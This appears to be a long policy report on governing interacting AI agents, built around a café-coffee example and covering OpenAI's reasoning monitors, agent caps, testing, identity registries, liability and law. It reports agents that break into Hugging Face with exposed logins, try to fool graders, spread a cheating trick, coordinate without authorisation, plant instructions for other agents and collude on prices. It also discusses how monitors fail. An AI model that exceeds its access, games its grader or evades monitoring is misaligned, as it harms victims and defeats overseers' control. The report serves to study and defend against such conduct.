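OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, when the model uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The rule applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the company's Astra-class models, which may have critical hacking abilities, it covers all tool use. The monitors look for signs of misconduct such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards.

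OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, before this procedure was introduced, staff found the message board and let the test continue. OpenAI is also developing severity levels under which unauthorised coordination between agents could be a reason to escalate.

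Together, the two limits allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. That would have been fast enough in July, when three days passed between the first messages on the new board and the break-in at Hugging Face, but too slow for Google DeepMind's mathematics agents, whose cheating trick spread within 27 minutes. OpenAI is working on tools that end a test if nobody responds to a page, and it wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. People would still control the agents in the sense that they decide beforehand what triggers the shutdown.

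In the coffee negotiation, a monitor could pause the purchasing agent when its reasoning shows it is about to reveal the highest price the chain would pay. The monitor can read the messages of the roaster's agent but not its reasoning, which the roaster does not share. An hour's pause would cost the chain little, but a company whose agents trade electricity might lose a lot of money to a false alarm. Monitors also need computing power.

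Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that AI monitoring of reasoning may not be a particularly effective defence. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the attack, said that the AI-written analysis they used was "often missing key details", wrong or hard to understand. Fortune's conclusion goes a little too far, because explaining a record of several million tokens is harder than noticing a suspicious passage in it. But staff who have half an hour to judge an alert will probably rely on the monitor's explanation, and a wrong explanation could lead them to dismiss a real problem.

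Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) raises another objection, which is that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. Reid and colleagues accept the objection but still consider written reasoning one of the best sources available, because a model uses it to work through a problem. The main test of OpenAI's monitors is still the company's own replay of the July incident.

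### A ceiling on the number of agents

Davenport's proposed limit of fewer than ten agents would apply to everyone, but a company can also set its own limit to suit the task. Reid and colleagues suggest caps on how many subagents run at once, how often they may call other services and how much computing power they use. These caps are meant to limit the damage after something else has failed. If the café chain allows five subagents at once, a faulty purchasing agent can run at most five useless price comparisons at a time.

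The same cap makes a search of 50 roasters take ten rounds instead of one. It also does not stop a single agent from sending one harmful message. The chain could base the cap on how many requests its reviewers can handle.

### Training agents to refuse and to stop

Suppose the chain wants organic beans for less than any roaster charges. An agent with a strong drive to finish might overspend or accept a doubtful certificate. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising that a task is broken or impossible, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses a main cause of the July incident, which was that agents rarely gave up. But the training could also make agents give up on tasks that are hard but possible, such as the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's mathematics agents worked on for days before one group found a proof.

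OpenAI is also building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their task when they meet "persuasive peers" or exposed login details. A purchasing agent with this training should check with the chain before it believes the roaster's agent about a change of plan. Too much distrust would also be harmful, since a warning from the roaster's agent about a contaminated shipment might be true. OpenAI's August reports describe this training but give no results for it.

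The café chain can't retrain a model that it rents, so it must rely on written instructions, which are weaker. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and co-workers in which models that summarised meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. Those tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Still, not giving an agent a secret it doesn't need is safer. The chain could keep its highest price in a separate program that checks each offer and returns only yes or no.

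### Testing the group

Each of the chain's agents might pass its own tests and still take part in the order for 1,500 kilograms. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system as it will run, over many rounds. The chain would begin with few agents and few permitted actions in a closed environment, and add more as it gains confidence. It would also cause faults on purpose. For example, a simulated sales agent could send contradictory quantities, reply late or disappear mid-negotiation. Testers would watch whether the other agents contain the fault or make it worse.

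Such tests can show that a safeguard offers less protection than it seems to. The chain might have a second agent check each order, on the assumption that two agents rarely make the same mistake. Elliot Kim and co-workers evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Reid and colleagues suggest using different models and hiding each agent's first answer from the others, which at least keeps one agent from copying another's mistake.

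Testing agents in groups is expensive, partly because the same starting point can lead to different results, so testers have to repeat each run. Existing methods use simplified simulations, which Reid and colleagues consider very different from real use. The roaster could also replace its sales agent the day after the chain finishes testing, and the results might not apply to the new agent.

### Failures between organisations

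The chain can apply all these measures to its own agents, but it can't inspect, retrain or switch off the roaster's. Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers by how much governance they share:

- **Singular governance:** One organisation governs every agent, as the chain does with its stock, purchasing and payments agents.
- **Federated governance:** Several organisations accept common rules, as the chain and the roaster would if they signed an agreement or traded on the same marketplace.
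- **Open environments:** No central authority governs the agents. This would be the case if the purchasing agent dealt with an unknown roaster that it found on the web.

A company can move to a harder tier without noticing. If the roaster replaces a human salesperson with an agent, the chain's purchasing agent becomes part of a larger group that nobody at the chain has tested.

Some second-tier measures have to be in the agreement between the organisations, and others in the systems they share. The table uses the coffee trade to illustrate several failures that Reid and colleagues describe.

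| Failure | In the coffee trade | Shared measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents interpret the same form differently | The chain orders 18 bags for 7 March, and the roaster prepares 18 crates for 3 July | Agreed definitions and joint tests |
| Records stop at the company's boundary | Nobody can establish which agent changed an order | A common log that reveals tampering |
| An agent bargains dishonestly | The sales agent invents a rival buyer | Rules of conduct, a cancellation period and a record of past behaviour |
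| Malicious instructions spread | The roaster's agent passes on an instruction that the chain's agent then sends to the dairy | Monitored channels and labels that trace text to its source |
| Sellers keep prices high | Rival roasters' agents match each other's price rises | Monitoring of prices across the whole marketplace |
| Many agents react at once | Thousands of buyers switch to the cheapest roaster, which raises its price, and then they all switch again | Delays before trades and automatic pauses |

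The first failure comes from an example by Reid and colleagues in which both agents receive the same record, with the quantity "18" and the date "03-07-2026". A fixed form doesn't help when the companies disagree about what its fields mean. Both companies want to avoid the mistake, and agreeing on units and date formats takes little effort, so they have good reason to do it.

High prices are harder to deal with. No roaster has an interest in monitoring its own agent for collusion, so Reid and colleagues want the marketplace's terms to require it. They also want every seller to share its monitoring data so that the marketplace can look for patterns no single seller can see. This would give the marketplace's operator a lot of power and commercially sensitive information. But organisations can sometimes cooperate without sharing everything. In a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, 13 banks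 improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

Reid and colleagues say that an organisation in an open environment should distrust other agents by default, and must contain and verify every interaction. This caution seems justified, since Riegler and Gautam, whom they cite, counted 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook. Participants can adopt voluntary standards and build shared infrastructure, but nobody can make an unknown participant join. Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk and where nobody can yet, but they do not recommend new laws.

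Most of the shared measures have so far only been proposed for AI agents. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents deliberately, even within their own organisation, and their agents that dealt with outsiders mostly had narrow jobs such as answering customers' questions. That leaves time to agree on rules before trade between different companies' agents becomes common, but there is little experience to base the rules on. Companies also have little reason to publish their failures, so it is hard for others to learn from them.

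### Governing the market itself

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind begin with a different danger. A group of limited agents might together be able to do any task that people routinely do, if each has skills the others lack and they can find and hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues call this "patchwork AGI", after artificial general intelligence, the usual name for a single system that can do all those tasks. It could develop gradually in a network that nobody designed for the purpose, and tests of individual agents would miss it. The researchers conclude that people should make each agent safe and also govern the setting in which agents trade and cooperate.

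*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies markets for AI agents, which it calls "sandbox economies", by whether someone designed them or they arose on their own, and by how easily activity crosses their boundaries. Tomašev and colleagues prefer a partly open market, in which every route in or out is known, monitored and restricted. A completely closed market would be safer, but agents couldn't use it to buy real goods, such as coffee for a café.

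They combine four layers of protection: the market's rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring by people and AI systems, and outside regulation such as liability law and insurance. No layer has to be perfect, as long as the layers don't all fail for the same reason. The market's rules are the most distinctive part of the proposal. In a coffee market, they might include:

- **Deposits.** A sales agent puts down money before an important deal and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
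- **Fees.** Each interaction costs a tiny amount, so that flooding a buyer with thousands of offers becomes expensive. An agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries also pays more than one that adds something new.
- **Circuit breakers.** Unusual activity first triggers limits on the agents involved and, if that isn't enough, a pause of the whole market.
- **Internal barriers.** Agents that run code can't directly call on agents that hold data, and have to go through a monitored gateway.

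Whether a deposit deters dishonesty depends on how accurately the overseer detects it. Suppose the roaster gains $500 when its agent lies about a delivery date, and the deposit is $2,000. The roaster still profits from lying on average if the overseer catches fewer than a quarter of the lies. If the overseer also wrongly punishes one honest deal in a hundred, the deposit costs an honest roaster an average of $20 per deal. Because the money belongs to the roaster, the deposit affects the agent only if the roaster responds by choosing a different agent or changing its instructions.

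Tomašev and colleagues argue that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one very powerful system, because people can regulate visible interactions instead of an opaque thought process. This is plausible for payments and contracts, which have a fixed form, but less convincing for conversations, because agents can develop slang or send messages that affect the receiver in ways people can't predict.

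The proposal also has economic problems, several of which Tomašev and colleagues raise themselves. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors may win. They propose a safety certificate that buyers would pay extra for, but the café chain will pay extra only if it trusts the certificate. Because agents may learn to stay just below a fixed limit, Tomašev and colleagues want some limits to change and remain secret. An honest roaster would then not know in advance what might get its agent suspended. Whoever controls the market's registry and can pause trading could also abuse that control.

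The market's rules can cover only the deals agents make inside it, so the market would still need to be isolated and the agents monitored for trades elsewhere.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice". They suggest building prototypes for narrow, easily controlled uses first. A market for coffee orders would be suitable, because if the experiment failed, the participants would lose some money and perhaps a delivery of coffee.

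## Identity, liability and law for agents that deal with one another

The café chain can switch off its own purchasing agent, but not the roaster's sales agent. Suppose the chain's manager spots a mistake and stops the purchasing agent a minute after it has agreed to buy 1,500 kilograms of coffee. By then, the roaster's agent may have hired a lorry through a freight company's agent. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation, its own organisation can't undo it alone. Undoing it requires the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, and all of these work at human speed.

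No single person can start or stop the whole exchange between agents, so other mechanisms have to provide part of that control, such as a system that traces each act to someone responsible or a law that makes that person pay for the harm. Most of these mechanisms take effect after an agent has acted, so they resemble the institutions that supporters of free communication rely on.

### Tracing an act to a person

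*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which someone lets a Claude agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the proposed connections, but nobody admits to owning it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

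Arbel and colleagues call tying each of an agent's acts to a human principal "thin" identification, and compare it to the rules requiring banks to verify their customers' identities. Identifying the person behind an agent is harder, partly because starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing someone's identity. Owners who fear liability would also prefer their agents to be hard to trace.

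This kind of identification can still work when an agent is copied. If every copy inherits the original's registration, all 17 copies can be traced to the same owner. Merging is harder because an agent formed from two owners' agents can be traced to both.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) separates three functions of an identity system. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or company. Certification lets someone make, check and withdraw claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID identifies one running copy of the agent and links it to those claims. The other side can then check the claims instead of relying on what the agent says about itself. For example, the café chain could digitally sign a statement that its agent may spend up to $5,000 per order, and the roaster's software could confirm that the chain signed it and has not withdrawn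 it.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a system that came out of a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and regulatory bodies. In the coffee trade, it might work like this:

1. The chain registers its agent with an independent registry, which issues an identifier that works like a licence plate.
2. The agent shows the identifier to the roaster's agent, which learns that someone answers for it, but not who.
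3. The roaster decides how much more it needs to know. It can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for parts of the agent's "profile". For a large order, it might ask what the agent may do and who authorised it.
4. If the agent causes harm, the roaster can trace it to the chain through the registry.

The profile would also list the AI models the agent uses, the tests they have undergone and the company that provides the agent. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could build all this from existing and proposed standards, without new legislation.

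Such a system works best for agents whose owners want others to trust them, because an attacker would not show its identifier. OpenAI's agents used exposed login details to get into Hugging Face. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the attack and OpenAI's report that its agents were responsible. A registry would have shortened that delay only if Hugging Face had turned away every agent without an identifier. But a website that does this has to make its human visitors prove that they are human, which Hadfield and colleagues count among the drawbacks.

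### Who can read the licence plate?

An identifier that lets a victim find an agent's owner can also let others track the owner. Suppose a woman's agent books a cancer specialist, asks a divorce lawyer about fees and looks for a smaller flat. Anyone who could match one permanent identifier across all three would learn far more about her than any one of those businesses does.

For this reason, Hadfield and colleagues propose "pairwise pseudonymous" identifiers. In login systems that already use them, each business sees a different identifier for the same customer, so businesses can't match their records. The registry can still link the identifiers, which would make it a tempting target for hackers and governments. Hadfield and colleagues suggest collecting little data and leaving the sensitive part with a neutral third party, which would release it only after due legal process.

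Pairwise identifiers make it harder for agents to build a reputation. If an agent cheats the roaster, the roaster can't warn the dairy about it, because the dairy knows the agent by a different identifier. Companies such as café chains already trade under their own names, so it seems better to give their agents permanent public identifiers and keep pairwise ones for private individuals.

Records create a similar conflict. Investigators want them complete, but *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), points out that organisations may use only the personal data they need for a given purpose. The regulators also imagine "transparency agents" that keep an audit trail of dealings between AI systems, but such an agent would see all of those dealings. A more private method is for each company to keep its own record and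 send the other a short code computed from each message. If either company later alters a message, its code no longer matches, so the change can be detected without anyone else having read the negotiation.

### Telling one agent from another

Arbel and colleagues think that finding an agent's human owner is not enough, and that the law should also act on the agent directly. They compare this to a case where a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Walmart. The company often couldn't have foreseen the crime, while the employee could have prevented it by not committing it. An agent's owner is in a similar position to Walmart, since checking the agent's every decision would defeat the purpose of having one.

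A penalty changes an agent's behaviour only if it reaches the right agent. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thick" identification for sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. This is hard because agents have no bodies and nobody has settled what counts as one agent. Suppose two identical copies of Claude are given different instructions, one to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. They might help each other or compete for the same travel budget. If a website bans the first copy for breaking the site's rules, the owner can start a new one in seconds.

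One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that identifiable humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate, and the AI manager that holds the certificate could give other agents narrow permissions, such as booking a car to the airport. If the A-corp harmed someone, a court could take the money its agents need to buy computing power. The manager would therefore have a strong reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose their agents badly would lose their money and disappear. Courts would not need to know how many agents an A-corp contained.

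This leaves the choice of partners largely to the agents and relies on money to make them careful. Reid and colleagues doubt that punishment can work this way, because they hold that an AI "is not sanctionable" and can't answer for its actions. Arbel and colleagues assume only that an agent can recognise that it will fail without resources, not that it fears punishment. The July attack suggests that penalties may teach agents to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it, since many of OpenAI's agents responded to an expected penalty by trying to fool the grader.

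A court also can't take more than the A-corp has. Suppose an A-corp owns $10,000 and can earn $3,000 by doing something that causes $1 million in damage. If victims have a one in five chance of tracing the damage to the A-corp, its average loss is $2,000, which is less than it earns. Compulsory insurance would help. Arbel and colleagues would also hold the human owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Hadfield and colleagues still worry that people will use A-corps to escape liability, and they think existing law may be able to provide accountability without A-corps.

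Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering President Javier Milei's proposal for companies of this kind, and that in July 2026 Delaware introduced a similar proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

### Who pays?

Companies can already be liable for what their AI systems tell people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. That case involved only one company and one chatbot. If the chatbot had repeated a mistake by another company's agent, the two companies could have blamed each other. DRCF expects that customers in such cases may struggle even to find out whom to complain to.

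One remedy is to assign responsibility in advance. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that workshop participants favoured this approach. Under strict liability, for example, a company pays for harm even if it was careful and nobody could reasonably have expected the harm. One company might answer for how the model is configured, another for its connection to tools, and a third for how it is used. Each would know its risk and could take precautions or buy insurance.

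Strict liability is harder to apply when two companies' agents cause harm together. When the chain orders 18 bags and the roaster prepares 18 crates, each company can say its agent acted correctly. Reid and colleagues recommend that business partners agree beforehand how to settle such disputes. Partners could, for instance, write into their contract that the seller's units always apply. An outsider harmed by the two agents has no such contract, so strict liability would probably help outsiders most.

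### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, the American AI AGENT Act and the British regulators' paper deal mainly with how companies use AI systems and what effects the systems have. None of them forbids communication between AI systems as such or proposes a licence for it, though such a law may exist elsewhere.

#### The European Union

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice faults and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions the risk that people will trust automatic recommendations too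 much. The duty has not yet taken effect.

Article 14 does not mention exchanges between AI systems. If an employer's recruitment system consists of several agents, they presumably count together as one system. The people overseeing it would then have to understand the agents' exchanges well enough to interpret the result, and be able to stop all the agents. But if the recruitment system negotiates with an applicant's own agent, the employer's duty covers only its own side, and the article does not require anyone to be able to stop both. Article 14 also wouldn't normally cover an agent buying coffee, because that is not a high-risk use.

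The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, call it the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interactions between agents. They want registries, unique IDs and central reporting of incidents, modelled on the tracking systems that let ships avoid each other. Agents are harder to track than ships because they can copy themselves and may exist for only twenty minutes.

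#### The United States

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would mostly expand AI agents' access to large online platforms. It would give people the right to have an agent act for them on these platforms, which would have to admit registered agents on fair terms. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), the June 2026 draft defined a large platform as one with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers.

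Companies that provide such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces consumer protection law. They would have to protect users' data, keep records in real time and avoid harming users to benefit themselves. The FTC could revoke the registration of a provider that broke the rules. Registration would work as a kind of licence for using platforms, but agents would not need it to communicate with each other.

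The June draft came closest to regulating dealings between agents when it barred an agent from passing its authority to another entity without the user's specific, revocable permission. A traveller's agent could ask an airline's agent for prices, but would need permission before letting another company's agent book in the traveller's name. This resembles the narrower rule under which a principal decides whom an agent may deal with, without approving each message.

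The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill, S. 5051, doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. If someone asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and it picks one at three times the expected price, the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider could all dispute who should pay. When the firm wrote, after METR's August report, the bill was still a proposal before the Senate's commerce committee.

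#### The United Kingdom

DRCF's March 2026 paper warns that agents may collude without being told to, but stresses that the evidence comes from controlled experiments or simulations. It also warns that agents might develop hidden ways to communicate. The research it cites shows that people can secretly train a model to hide messages in ordinary text, but not that models would do so unprompted.

The regulators think that they and firms may need new tools to detect harm that arises only from groups of agents, but they do not propose any new prohibitions. They think existing law on competition, consumers, data and finance already applies, and that a company remains responsible for its agents however independently they act. The paper is meant to encourage discussion and does not state the regulators' policy.

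The DRCF recommends clear thresholds at which an agent must ask a person for approval, such as before it hands over payment details. British data protection law already requires human involvement in some automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Some companies told the regulators that they couldn't realistically monitor every step between agents and would prefer oversight of outcomes. Such oversight would work for detecting pricing agents that collude without messages, but it would come too late to stop an irreversible payment.

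Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) calls the DRCF's paper strong on risks and light on remedies. The law firm also sees a tension between the claim that existing rules are adequate and the new kinds of harm the paper describes. That criticism seems fair for pricing agents that collude without an agreement.

### Agents that cross borders

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* announced a set of proposals on 2 September 2026 under the title *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*. They grew out of a workshop in Paris that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. The foundation lists five areas for action:

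- **Identify:** standard IDs for agents and registries of models.
- **Evaluate:** tests of how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude.
- **Monitor:** continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of AI systems.
- **Report:** ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** liability, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

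None of these five areas requires a person to approve each exchange, and automatic containment would act before a person could. It is less clear who should carry out the actions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) advertised a 10 September seminar about which organisations were best placed to carry out each one.

In an essay for SIPRI, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva consider the case where the owners are states. Suppose one country uses AI agents to attack computer networks and another uses them for defence. The attacking agents may learn that more aggressive attacks achieve more, and the defending agents may learn that striking back works better than waiting. Each side's agents would be pursuing their assigned goals, yet the two countries could end up in a conflict that neither government chose. The essay cites the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms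 reacting to each other contributed to a 15-minute fall in American share prices.

Registries and lawsuits would do little here, since a state won't register its hackers and its victims may have no court to go to. The essay calls for human oversight and procedures to prevent escalation. But a government that pauses its defences first may fear an attack while it waits, so both sides would probably have to agree on a pause in advance.

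The essay also proposes a "social contract", meaning norms for how agents treat each other. It proposes neutral test environments where different companies' agents can meet, because no framework required or enabled companies to run such tests together. It suggests that bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, could help coordinate the tests. Companies might well join, but states are less likely to bring their cyber agents, because this would show rivals what the agents can do.

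The case for international rules rests more on plausible scenarios than on observed conflicts between states' agents. Its supporters are also connected. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded the SIPRI essay, and Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz work for the foundation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

### The price of strict rules

Strict rules can favour large firms because many compliance costs don't depend on a firm's size. If it costs $50,000 a year to register, audit and insure an agent, that is 10% of revenue for a business with revenue of $500,000, but 0.05% for one with revenue of $100 million. Small firms, start-ups and sole traders told the DRCF that privacy rules can take a lot of time to work through. They asked for clearer guidance, which wouldn't require weakening the rules.

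Bans can also stop useful services that pose little risk. Lewis Silkin reports that many large companies now forbid their suppliers to use AI agents at all. Such a ban covers even an agent that handles a supplier's own invoices and never touches the buyer's data. To illustrate the potential benefits, the firm cites a study in which an AI assistant in customer support raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 15%. The study did not examine dealings between different companies' agents, so it is weak evidence about them.

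A lack of suitable rules can be a barrier too. Reid and colleagues say that many agents never get past trials because risk assessors won't approve a system when they can't list everything it might do. Shared standards could especially help small firms. If an unknown roaster's agent can prove who is responsible for it, a large buyer has less reason to deal only with firms it already knows. Whether rules favour large firms also depends on who has to comply with them. S. 5051 would put its access duties on large platforms, which might give small providers of agents a way in.

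Hadfield and colleagues would make the requirements stricter as the stakes rise, much as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. An agent could buy milk without showing an ID, but would need one to rent AI chips or order biological materials. This answers much of the objection for everyday trade.

Payments are harder to regulate. If banks shut agents out, agents may turn to cryptocurrencies, which have little oversight and irreversible transactions. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train agents to refuse such payments unless a person has explicitly approved them. That person would then decide before the payment is made, while it can still be stopped.
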